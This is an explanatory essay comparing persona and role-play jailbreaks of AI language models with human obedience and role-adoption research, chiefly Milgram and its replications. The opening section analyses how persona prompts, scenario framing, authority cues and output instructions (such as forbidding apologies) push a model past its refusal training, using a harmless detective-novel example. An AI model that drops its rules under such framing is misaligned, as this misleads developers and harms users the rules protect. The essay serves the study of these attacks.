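# Persona and role-play jailbreaks compared with obedience and role adoption in people

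## What is being compared, and what would count as a likeness

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI language model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. Many well-known jailbreaks work by giving the model a character to play, or by presenting the request as approved by an expert or official. Social psychologists have long run experiments that look similar, in which they put a volunteer in a role, or in front of an authority, and watch whether the volunteer does things he or she would normally refuse to do. Whether one can explain the other depends on what counts as a likeness and on what exactly a jailbreak contains.

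### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and computes again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of existing text, a stage called pre-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that good prediction takes more than grammar. For example, to sensibly continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The researchers, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

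A model that has only been pre-trained makes a poor assistant. It may continue a question with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Developers traditionally fix this by laying out the input as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and having the model write the Assistant's lines. In post-training, they adjust the model on such dialogues, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and weakening harmful ones. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Companies often put separate filters around a model too, but the model's own refusal is predicted text like everything else the Assistant says, and in principle anything in the prompt can shift it.

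In a finished product, the input is a list of messages, each labelled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, distinguishes system messages, which come from OpenAI, from developer messages, which come from whoever built the app, and user messages, which normally come from the person typing. (Elsewhere, "system message" or "system prompt" tends to mean any standing instructions at the start of a conversation, whoever wrote them.) When instructions conflict, those with higher authority take priority. "Root" rules, which no message can override, rank highest, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines, which are mild defaults that context alone can set aside. Quoted text and the output of tools such as web search have no authority by default. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October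 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

A model of this kind therefore has something like a chain of command, but unlike in a human one, rank depends on the channel a message comes through rather than the person who sends it. The application sets the label on each message, so a user who types that she runs the company has still sent a user message, and the model can't call her office to check. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the related point that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent.

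Asking a model to play a part is also acceptable. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing, which is at the bottom of the order of rules. The request is supposed to leave the root rules, at the top, in place. A persona jailbreak occurs when playing the part leads the model to break those root rules too.

OpenAI writes that it can reach the top partly because no training process can cover every situation, and because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. For example, a model might learn to refuse requests that sound sinister when its developers wanted it to refuse harmful ones. The training examples may not reveal this mistake, so it may go unnoticed until someone makes a harmful request in a cheerful tone.

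### Four ingredients that usually arrive together

Only some jailbreaks resemble social situations. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, one of which disguises the request itself, for instance by misspelling or splitting words. Disguising a request doesn't resemble obedience. The jailbreaks worth comparing with it leave the request readable and change what surrounds it, using four different elements.

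To distinguish these, suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. A reader asks for the name, and the model declines. The reader can then try four things.

| Ingredient | Definition | In the detective-novel case |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | An instruction that assigns the model a character, profession or identity to speak as | The model is to speak as the family's gossipy old butler |
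| Scenario framing | A fictional or professional setting around the request, as distinct from the persona | The question comes up during a rehearsal of a radio play |
| Authority cue | A sign that the request comes from, or has the approval of, someone with rank or expertise | The reader signs as the novel's editor |
| Output instructions | Directions about the form of the answer | The reader wants one surname, with no apology or explanation |

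Each of these can occur without the others. A prompt can include the gossiping butler without the play, or the editor without the butler. But a reader who really wants the name will probably use all four at once, and if the model then gives it, nobody can tell which ingredient caused it to. To find out, an experimenter would have to test all sixteen combinations of the four. Removing one ingredient at a time from the full prompt takes fewer tests but can mislead. If the editor's signature and the radio play are each enough alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both seem to have no effect.

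Published classifications mostly don't separate the four. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material a model will process), puts persona under scenario framing, with stories and games. Giarrusso and colleagues also group role play with fiction and harmless-looking professional contexts, but they split authority between two families, counting an appeal to a trusted expert as persuasion and a claim to administrator rights as privilege escalation. *GUARD* (2025) breaks existing jailbreaks into eight characteristics, among them the role's name, its supposed capabilities, its obligation to answer, and the format of the response, including any set opening words. These classifications are reasonable for catching attacks but poorly suited to studying whether playing a role, as such, changes what a model will do.

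Persona prompts and authority cues are most easily confused when they mention a profession. Telling the model that it is an editor is a persona prompt, while a user's claim to be an editor is an authority cue. The first corresponds to a person being given a rank and the second to a person facing someone who has one, and these situations have little in common.

Unlike the other elements, output instructions have no obvious equivalent in the human experiments. We wouldn't expect a person to become more willing to betray a secret because the answer has to fit on one line. But a language model computes each token from the text so far, including its own reply. An instruction that forbids apologies rules out the way a refusal usually begins, which could have a large effect even without any role or authority. If a famous role-play prompt worked because of a line about formatting, its likeness to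 human role-playing would be incidental.

### Situational compliance and the human research

The two sides of the comparison supposedly share situational compliance, in which the situation, rather than a lasting change in values, leads someone to do what they would otherwise refuse to do. A mild case is a shy man who sings karaoke because everyone else at the table has already sung. He hasn't come to like singing in public, and next week he will say no again.

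Both halves of the definition are easier to check in a model than in a person. Testing "would otherwise refuse" means comparing the same individual in the same state, with and without the feature in question. With a model, you can open a fresh conversation and leave the feature out. A person remembers the first attempt, so psychologists usually compare groups instead. Lasting change is easier to check in a model because a prompt doesn't alter the numbers that training fixed inside it, and each new conversation starts from the same place unless the product carries a memory between chats. Further training that changes how a model behaves everywhere falls outside the definition.

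The definition also leaves open whether the compliance is a mistake. If the reader is the novel's editor, giving her the name may be sensible, and a person who follows a scientist's instructions may have reasonable grounds to think the scientist has checked that they are safe. The compliance is a mistake only if the feature that changed the decision is false, or wouldn't justify the answer even if it were true.

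Three areas of research on people are relevant to this comparison. Obedience researchers study when people carry out harmful orders from an authority. In the best-known example, Stanley Milgram's experiment, an experimenter told participants to give another person what looked like electric shocks. Researchers who study role adoption look at how people behave when given a role, as in the Stanford prison experiment, where students played guards and prisoners. The third area is research on demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment from which participants learn what is expected of them. Researchers in this area study how far participants are playing along with the study.

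Authority cues in jailbreaks correspond roughly to the obedience research, and persona prompts to the research on roles. Demand characteristics offer a rival explanation of results in both fields. Participants may have seen what the experimenter hoped for and supplied it. Similarly, with models, framing a question as part of a radio play may work as a pretext, or it may simply show what sort of text should come next.

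### Behaviour, moderators, mechanism

People and models could be alike at three levels, and an argument that holds at one may fail at the next.

The weakest claim is that models and people show the same behaviour, in that both comply more when the feature is present. Even this requires an assumption about what to count. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) warns that model outputs often differ a lot from the measures cognitive scientists collect from people. It calls for critical scrutiny of "linking hypotheses", the assumptions about which quantity in the model corresponds to which human measurement. An obedience experiment typically counts how many people carry on to the end. A jailbreak test reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. If a model gives away the murderer in 60 runs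 out of 100, that could be like 60 people out of 100 giving in, or like one person giving in some of the time. The number alone doesn't settle which reading is right, and each calls for different human data.

A stronger claim is that the two share moderators, the features of a situation that raise or lower compliance. If a colleague's objection makes people less likely to comply, an objecting voice in the prompt would have the same effect on a model, and both would comply more readily with someone of higher rank. Shared moderators would be stronger evidence of a likeness than shared behaviour, because many processes could raise compliance but far fewer would produce the same pattern of rises and falls. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to compare at this level of detail, noting that a model can reproduce the direction of a human effect while making different errors.

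The strongest claim is that the same mechanism produces compliance in people and models. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. A claim about shared mechanism is best read as one about procedure, so it doesn't require brains and computer chips to work alike. Linguists disagree about whether to expect a match even in procedure. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses a thought experiment in which Resnik, a critic, imagines boxes that belong to aliens and asks why anyone would expect what happens in them to correspond to what happens in human cognition. The paper grants that this is a good picture of the current situation, but replies that researchers keep finding parallels between the structures linguists posit and those that emerge inside models. Both sides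 can agree that similar output doesn't settle the question. *LLMorphism* (2026) calls the step from similar language to similar cognition tempting but not logically valid.

A person and a model can behave alike for different reasons. Suppose a manager has told a bookshop clerk never to give away an ending. A caller says she is the editor of a detective novel and needs the murderer's name to check a proof. The clerk tells her, a little uneasily, because refusing an editor feels rude and might mean trouble later. A model that receives the same claim also gives the name. But its refusal training may have included thousands of requests from curious readers and none from editors, so that the habit of refusing never extended to messages like this. Or perhaps editors' requests mostly get cooperative replies in the text it learned from, so the caller's claim made a cooperative reply more probable.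 Neither explanation involves concern about being rude or getting into trouble.

Changing the situation can rule out some of these explanations. If the caller is a dentist, the clerk refuses, but a model that learned to refuse only ordinary readers would presumably still answer. The clerk and the model would then differ in their moderators, the conditions that strengthen or weaken the behaviour. Matching moderators, however, would not prove a shared mechanism. A model that had learned from human writing how people treat editors could refuse the dentist, help the editor, and help the editor-in-chief even faster. It would match the clerk in every case, even though it has no job to lose. Shared moderators are better evidence than shared behaviour, but establishing a mechanism requires examining the process itself.

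The model might produce the name because it represents the Assistant as a deferential character and predicts what such a character would do. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to speak of the beliefs and goals of a character in generated text, though speaking that way of the model generating it may be problematic. On that view, deference would be a real part of the process, and changing what the character believes about the caller should change the answer, much as it would for the clerk. That seems enough to call it a partial likeness of mechanism, but a likeness to the clerk's fear of trouble would need separate evidence.

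How far we can rely on this middle case depends on how much of a model's behaviour the character explains, and Anthropic says it is unsure about this. Post-training might also give a model goals of its own, beyond producing plausible text. Longer and more intensive post-training might make future models less like characters, so a likeness that holds for one generation of models might not hold for the next.

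## Obedience experiments on people and their replications

Much of the evidence on what raises or lowers compliance in people comes from experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University between August 1961 and May 1962. Other researchers have since repeated parts of them, mostly with similar results, but still disagree about why the participants complied.

### Milgram's first experiment

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from in and around New Haven and paid them $4.50 each to take part in what he called a study of memory and learning. On arrival, each participant met a stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat, played by a high school biology teacher, and a mild-mannered man who seemed to be another volunteer. The second man was an accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part.

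The experimenter said that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and that one man would be the teacher and the other the learner. The two men drew slips of paper for the roles, but both slips read "Teacher", so the real participant was always the teacher. The participant then watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room and attach an electrode to his wrist. The experimenter said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would do no permanent damage.

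Back in his own room, the participant sat at a shock generator with a row of 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The machine was fake, but a hidden battery gave the participant one real 45-volt shock to convince him it worked.

The participant read out pairs of words and tested whether the learner remembered them. For each wrong answer, the participant had to announce the voltage and give a shock one switch higher than the last. The learner gave about three wrong answers for each right one. In this first version, the learner didn't protest until the twentieth switch, at 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and the participant heard nothing from him after that. The experimenter said to treat silence as a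 wrong answer and carry on.

When a participant hesitated, the experimenter had four scripted replies, called prods, and used each one only if the previous one failed. He started with "Please continue", then said that the experiment required the participant to go on, then that going on was absolutely essential, and finally that the participant had no other choice. If the participant still refused, the session ended. The experimenter had no way to enforce the prods, and he had already told participants that the money was theirs whatever happened.

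Milgram had asked 14 Yale psychology students how many people out of 100 would go all the way to 450 volts, and on average they guessed 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) did. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Of the 14 who refused, five stopped when the pounding began, four stopped after one more shock, and the other five had all stopped by 375 volts.

Few of the participants seemed comfortable. Milgram saw men sweat, tremble, stutter and dig their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. Some called the experiment senseless but continued. If they believed the shocks were real, which critics have questioned, this was a strong form of situational compliance, because they were doing something they openly disapproved of for a man who couldn't punish them.

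### What raised and lowered obedience

Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, started from the premise that people should establish what the obedience studies found before generalising broadly from them. The 65% figure alone is a poor summary of those findings. Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, with 20 or 40 people in each, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined the results in *Meta-Milgram*. In the 21 versions where obeying meant going up to 450 volts, 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) did so. The rate varied between versions from 1 in 40 participants to 37 in 40.

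| What happened in this version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two fellow teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| The learner, in the next room, only pounded on the wall (the first experiment) | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| The learner, in the next room, cried out | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
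| The experimenter left and put a fellow volunteer in charge | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| The experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| The participant held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| The experimenter left, giving a phone number | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 4 of 20 | 20% |
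| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| The participant chose the voltage himself | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

When the experimenter let participants choose the voltage (last row), almost nobody chose a high one, which makes it hard to argue that participants simply took the chance to hurt someone. In another version, not included in the 43.6%, the learner asked to carry on but the experimenter told participants to stop, and all 20 did.

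Many versions differ in more than one way, so comparing them in pairs can mislead. Nick Haslam and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of an outcome while holding the other features constant. Of the 14 features they coded, eight had an independent effect. The largest effect came from whether the experimenter explicitly told the participant to increase the shocks, followed by whether colleagues refused, then the learner's closeness and whether the participant gave the shocks in person. Obedience also fell when the experimenter was absent or when experimenters disagreed.

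Legitimacy and prestige, which textbooks often emphasise, had much less effect on obedience. In one version, a fellow volunteer suggested the shock levels but nobody ordered an increase, and only 4 of 20 people obeyed. Textbooks commonly cite this version as evidence that people don't obey someone without proper standing, but 11 of 20 obeyed when the experimenter gave a volunteer the authority to set the levels. The regression linked an illegitimate authority with slightly more obedience, although the researchers think this may be an artefact of overlapping features.

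Milgram also tested the effect of prestige by repeating one version in a shabby office in Bridgeport, with no visible link to Yale. Obedience was 47.5%, compared with 65% in the matching version at Yale. But when Milgram ran that version at Yale with different actors, obedience was 50%, so changing the actors made nearly as much difference as removing the link to the university.

These estimates have limits. Four of the eight effects each depend on a single version of the experiment, and the estimate for disagreeing experimenters, for instance, is based on 20 people. Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his four prods. Still, the pattern is specific enough to compare with the behavior of language models. For example, a model that became much more compliant whenever a prompt mentioned a famous university would fit the textbook account of Milgram's participants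 better than it would fit their actual behavior.

### Replications that stop at 150 volts

Ethics boards no longer allow the full procedure, so in 2009 Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, used a shortened version. Jarrett (2011) explains in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* that Burger had noticed that 79% of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts, where the learner first cried out in distress, continued to the end. Burger stopped his experiment at 150 volts and counted how many people were willing to go on.

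*Obedience to Authority*, a teaching chapter by Uzelac and Yang, lists Burger's other safeguards, including screening out people who might react badly and telling participants several times that they could leave and keep their money. Even so, 70% were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's matching version, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Burger also had some participants first watch another person refuse, and these participants obeyed as often as the others. This seems to contradict one of Milgram's strongest results, that obedience fell to 10% when two fellow teachers refused. But Burger used only one refuser, and Miller (2009), in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram"*, considers the set-ups too different for a clear explanation of the conflicting results. One refuser may not be enough, or the effect may appear only later in the experiment.

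A group of Polish psychologists has since used Burger's procedure several times, ending the session at the tenth switch, 150 volts. In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017), 90% of participants pressed every switch. The study also varied the learner's sex. Three times as many participants refused when the learner was a woman, but so few refused overall that the difference could easily have been chance.

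Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero (2025), in *Authority Knows No Gender*, varied the experimenter's gender instead. Half of their 80 volunteers met a male professor, and 90% of that group went to the end. The other half met a female professor, and 88% went to the end. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, also describes their follow-up, in which nearly 800 Polish internet users imagined being in the experiment and said when they would stop. The professor's gender again made no difference. The follow-up is weaker evidence because people are bad at predicting what they would do in this experiment, as the Yale students' guesses showed.

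The same group objected that Milgram's "teacher" doesn't teach, but only examines the learner and punishes mistakes. A real teacher might feel partly responsible for a pupil's errors, and so be less willing to punish them. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), Grzyb and Doliński had 40 people spend about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables, while another 40 waited as he studied alone. Thirty-one of those who had taught him went to 150 volts, compared with 36 of the examiners.

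The paper's title overstates these results. The difference was not statistically significant, and in the researchers' Bayesian analysis the completion figures were about seven times as probable if teaching had no effect as under the alternative they specified. The experimenter did need more prods to keep the teachers going, which suggests that teaching made people more hesitant but leaves open whether it would have made them stop.

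Burger's replication stopped at 150 volts, so it can't show how many participants would have continued to 450. In Milgram's first experiment every refusal came at 300 volts or later, so a version that stopped at 150 volts would have recorded 100% obedience. In later versions the learner complained earlier, but participants who reached 150 volts still hadn't faced a learner who refused to answer or fell silent. If 79% of the people who passed Burger's cut-off had continued to the end, about 55% of all his participants would have reached 450 volts. This estimate extrapolates from people in the 1960s to a group that Burger had screened and repeatedly told they could leave.

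The Polish figure of 90% is also less comparable with Burger's 70% than it looks. Burger counted people who were willing to go on after the learner's protest at 150 volts, whereas the Polish researchers counted people who pressed the 150-volt switch. In the teaching study, to spare participants stress, they also removed the learner's final demand to be let out, which had given Milgram's participants a strong reason to stop. When nine in ten people obey under every condition, a difference between conditions is hard to detect.

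### Orders over the telephone

Some of the research took place outside the laboratory. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published a study in which a man phoned nurses at work, introduced himself as a doctor they had never met, and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules forbade taking such orders by phone. Of 22 nurses, 21 were about to give the drug (actually a harmless substitute) when an observer stopped them.

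In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson reported nearly the opposite result. Their caller ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and used the name of a doctor they had heard of. The nurses could also talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 got as far as preparing to give the overdose.

Because Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, nobody can tell which change mattered most. But a nurse who knows the drug can see that the dose is dangerous, whereas with an unfamiliar drug she may reasonably suppose that the doctor knows something she doesn't, so some of Hofling's nurses may have been deferring to the doctor's expertise more than to rank.

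These studies resemble an authority cue in a prompt more closely than Milgram's do. Milgram's participants could see the experimenter, his coat and his laboratory, while the nurses had only a stranger's word that he was a doctor. A model that receives a similar claim in a user message is in much the same position, except that it usually cannot consult a colleague.

### The prod that nobody obeyed

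When Burger and two colleagues re-examined his 2009 sessions, they found that the experimenter's prods worked less well the more they resembled orders. After "Please continue", 64% of the people who had hesitated went on. The second prod worked on 46%, the third on 10%, and no one continued after being told that there was no other choice. This finding counts against the common summary of Milgram's work, that ordinary people follow orders.

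The order of the prods confounds those percentages, as Alexander Haslam (not the psychologist Nick Haslam), Reicher and Birney (2014) point out in *Nothing by mere authority*. The experimenter used the fourth prod only on people who had already resisted the first three. By then they may have made up their minds, and a polite request might have failed as often.

The three psychologists ran an online experiment to separate the effect of the prods' wording from the effect of their order. Each of 100 people received only one of the four prods, repeatedly, while choosing an insulting word for each of 30 groups of people in photographs. The groups began with the Ku Klux Klan, who were easy to insult, and ended with a family walking in a park. People who read that the experiment required them to continue kept going longer than those who read "Please continue" or those who read that they had no choice.

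The researchers conclude that appeals to science motivate people and orders don't. The first claim has better support. The direct order and the polite request both did worse than the appeal to the experiment, and the reported tests don't show a reliable difference between the order and the request. The appeal to science may also have helped only because it gave a reason. When a separate group rated what each prod conveyed, their ratings for "refers to scientific requirements" and "gives a justification" were perfectly correlated. The comparison with shock experiments is also limited, because calling a family lazy on a web page is much easier than shocking a man who is crying out.

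Grzyb and Doliński offer another explanation, that the fourth prod failed because it broke a promise. The experimenter had told participants they could leave at any time, then told them they couldn't. This fits Burger's sessions well, because he gave that assurance repeatedly, but it fits Milgram's first experiment less well, because in the published procedure the experimenter promised only that participants could keep the money.

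This is consistent with Nick Haslam and colleagues' finding that explicit direction mattered most. Participants rarely raised the voltage unless someone told them to, but once they had objected, telling them they had no choice didn't make them more likely to continue. If models responded the same way, a prompt that told them to go ahead would work better than one that left the decision to them, while a prompt that denied they had any choice would add nothing or backfire.

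### Why people went along

Nick Haslam and colleagues found that factors involving the experimenter, such as his presence and directions, predicted obedience in the experiments about as well as those involving the learner, such as how close he was to the participant. A theory based only on surrender to authority would leave half of this pattern unexplained because it ignores the learner.

In 1974, Milgram explained obedience by proposing that people can switch from acting on their own account to seeing themselves as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes. In this state, which he called the agentic state, they no longer feel fully responsible for what they do, although they may still find it distressing.

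Some evidence links obedience to a weaker sense of responsibility. Burger's group found that participants who spoke of being responsible for their actions were the least likely to go past 150 volts. Those who voiced concern for the learner needed more prods but were just as likely to continue. Feeling responsible may lead people to refuse, as Milgram's theory implies, or people who are going to refuse may be more inclined to talk about responsibility.

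Other researchers have looked for signs of the agentic state by measuring people's sense of time. When someone presses a key and a beep follows, the gap seems shorter if the press was voluntary. Psychologists treat this shortening as an indirect measure of feeling in control. *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* (Caspar et al., 2022) cites several experiments in which people following orders showed less of this shortening than people choosing freely, and also reported feeling less responsible. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action and results* (Akyüz et al., 2024) likewise found that the gap seemed longer under orders. But the weaker sense of control could be a result of obeying rather than its cause.

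Some evidence also counts against the theory. After some of his experiments, Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had obeyed fully assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they assigned themselves. Grzyb and Doliński, who defend the agentic state, reply that people may have felt differently while they were pressing the switches. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test.

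Participants didn't behave like mere instruments. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018), Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues found signs that people were trying to help the learner, such as stressing the correct answer as they read out the choices, even among those who went on giving shocks. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023), Götz and colleagues ordered people to kill insects and found that they obeyed less when the instructions emphasised that the decision was theirs. The researchers find their results hard to reconcile with the idea that people switch into a state that relieves them of responsibility. Judging from the video recordings, most of those who obeyed seemed to feel obligated.

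A simpler explanation is gradual commitment. The first shock is barely noticeable, and each one after that is only 15 volts stronger. Someone who has just given 135 volts has no obvious reason to stop at 150, and stopping would raise the awkward question of why 135 was acceptable.

The small steps between shocks probably made it easier to begin, but they can't explain why obedience varied so much. The steps were the same size in all 23 of Milgram's versions, but obedience rates ranged from 2.5% to 92.5%. In the first experiment, nobody quit during the first 19 shocks, although gradual commitment suggests that quitting should have been easiest then. The refusals began when the learner pounded on the wall. The psychologist Dominic Packer reviewed eight of Milgram's versions and found that people also tended to stop when the learner's protests became vocal. The learner's reactions seem to have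 mattered more than how many shocks the participant had already given.

People may also obey because they find it hard to defy someone face to face. Grzyb and Doliński cite an analysis by Künstler (2024) in which an average of 55% of participants completed the versions where stopping meant directly confronting the experimenter, compared with 11% in the other versions. This could explain why obedience fell when the experimenter left the room. But participants who could choose the voltage also had no order to disobey, so the comparison doesn't separate the fear of confrontation from the effect of the order.

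Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher explain obedience in Milgram's experiments as **engaged followership** rather than passivity. They argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and the science he represented, and stopped when they identified more with the learner. In *Working toward the experimenter* (2012), Reicher, Haslam and Smith asked psychologists and students to read descriptions of 15 versions of the experiment and rate how much each would make a participant identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Versions with higher ratings for the experimenter had more obedience, and those with higher ratings for the learner had less.

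This explanation has the advantage of accounting for both sides of the participant's situation. But Milgram never measured identification, and Haslam, Reicher and Millard acknowledge in *Shock Treatment* (2015) that such ratings are estimates made after the fact. Grzyb and Doliński add that the experts expected participants to identify more with the learner in one of the versions with the highest obedience. One exception doesn't undo a correlation across 15 versions, but this one is awkward for the explanation because Milgram used that version as his new baseline.

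Direct tests have given mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told some people that an unpleasant online task would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science, expecting neuroscience to seem more like real science. The neuroscience group completed more of the task in two studies but not in a third. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) presented a shock experiment as a commercial marketing test, and participants obeyed as often as when it was presented as science. Perhaps people identify with any project they have agreed to help with, but then the theory would not predict much about when they will refuse.

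Milgram's participants seldom mentioned science themselves. *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that the sociologists Hollander and Turowetz studied 91 of the interviews he held after his experiments. Fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants referred to the importance of the experiment, and only six of the 91 people used the word "science" or "scientific". Far more of the obedient participants said they had assumed that the learner wasn't being harmed. They may not have known why they acted as they did, or may have been excusing themselves, but few used devotion to science as an excuse even though it would have been a flattering one.

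### A test with real shocks

Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, measured identification with the experimenter in the same people who received the orders. They recruited 70 people in Belgium and tested them in pairs. One person sat with electrodes on one hand while the other, in a separate room, watched that hand on a screen and heard recorded instructions through headphones. In 64 of 96 rounds, the instruction was to give a shock. The shocks were real and mildly painful, at a level each person had agreed to beforehand. The two swapped places halfway through.

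At the end, participants filled in a questionnaire about how strongly they identified with the experimenter, and the researchers split them at the midpoint into a low and a high group. Participants refused to give a shock in 22.4% of rounds on average, and the two groups hardly differed. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were about five times as probable if identification made no difference as if it did.

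This counts against the claim that identification is the main reason people obey, but identification may still matter. Even the "low" group averaged 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, so few participants can have felt hostile or even indifferent to the experimenter. They answered the questionnaire after the task, so obeying or refusing could have changed how they felt about her. The task also lacked much of what made Milgram's hard to leave, such as the rising voltage and an experimenter in the room who pressed people to go on. A stronger test would change how much people identify with the experimenter before the orders begin.

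The experiment did not clearly support the theory of the agentic state either. As that theory predicts, people who felt more responsible refused more often, although they too gave their ratings afterwards. Le and Caspar also found that participants had a weaker sense of control, judging by their sense of time, when they obeyed an order to give a shock than when they refused one. But their sense of control was about as strong when they obeyed an order *not* to give a shock as when they refused to give one. If following orders were enough to make people feel like instruments, their sense of control should have been weaker whichever order they obeyed. Causing pain may have weakened it, whether in general or only on someone else's instructions. Shocks that people gave against orders could help to distinguish these explanations, but only 30 of the 62 participants in this analysis gave any, mostly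 five or fewer, and the researchers left those shocks out of their main comparison. The experiment also had no rounds in which people chose freely without an order.

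## Demand characteristics and what Milgram's participants believed

The volunteers in Le and Caspar's experiment knew the shocks were real because they took turns receiving them. Milgram's volunteers had to judge from the experimenter's word, an impressive machine and some noises through a wall. In 1968, the psychiatrist Martin Orne and his colleague Charles Holland argued that if most of these volunteers guessed nobody was getting hurt, they weren't doing something they would otherwise have refused to do, and Milgram's results show much less about situational compliance than they seem to. The argument used ideas Orne had developed while studying hypnosis.

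### Volunteers who want the study to work

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes failing to find a task that people who weren't hypnotised would refuse or quickly abandon. He needed one to test whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does.

In one attempt, the experimenter gave each volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random digits and told them to add up every pair of neighbouring numbers. Each sheet required 224 additions. He took away the volunteers' watches, told them to keep working and said he would return eventually. They were still working five and a half hours later, when he gave up.

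Orne's team then made the task openly pointless. After finishing each sheet, volunteers took a card from a pile for their next instruction, which was always to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They still continued for several hours, with little sign of hostility. When the researchers asked about the task afterwards, the volunteers always had some explanation, such as that it was a test of endurance.

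These informal trials had three or four people in each group, but they suggest that agreeing to be in an experiment changes what people will do. Orne also describes acquaintances being asked to do five push-ups. Those who had first agreed to do the experimenter a favour typically asked "Why?", while those who had first agreed to take part in a short experiment typically asked "Where?"

Orne thought that most volunteers respect science and hope the study will succeed, so they try to be what he called a "good subject". At the end of a session they often asked whether they had ruined the experiment. To be useful, they had to work out what the researcher hoped to find, and Orne used the term **demand characteristics** for the cues that helped them do so. These cues can come from campus rumours, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, if volunteers take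 the same test before and after a treatment, they can easily guess that the researcher expects their scores to change.

He thought volunteers mostly responded to hints without being clearly aware of it, and weren't usually faking. He also thought a hint that was too obvious could backfire, because people who noticed it would try especially hard to be honest.

Orne and Karl Scheibe tested how much such cues alone could affect people. Other researchers had reported hallucinations and similar effects in people deprived of sights and sounds. Orne and Scheibe had volunteers spend four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button. The other had no button and was told it was a control group. On 13 of 14 measures, the groups differed in the predicted direction, as if the people with the button had undergone some sensory deprivation.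 Only six of these differences were significant, even at a lenient 10% threshold, but a pattern this consistent would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand.

Volunteers' beliefs about a study can strongly affect its results, as an experiment on lie detection shows. Earlier researchers had found that people became harder to catch after hearing that the lie detector had caught them, which contradicted the experience of professional interrogators. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, explains that many students thought only habitual liars could beat a lie detector, so they wanted to be caught, unlike real suspects.

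Orne and his colleague Gustafson therefore told one group of students that the lie detector fails on psychopaths and habitual liars, and another group that highly intelligent and mature people can fool it. Each student tried to conceal a number. After a first round, the experimenter told a random half of each group that the machine had found their number, and told the others that it had failed. In the second round, the students who hadn't got the result they hoped for had the strongest skin responses to their number. The experimenter hadn't told anyone to respond differently, and the groups hadn't differed in the first round.

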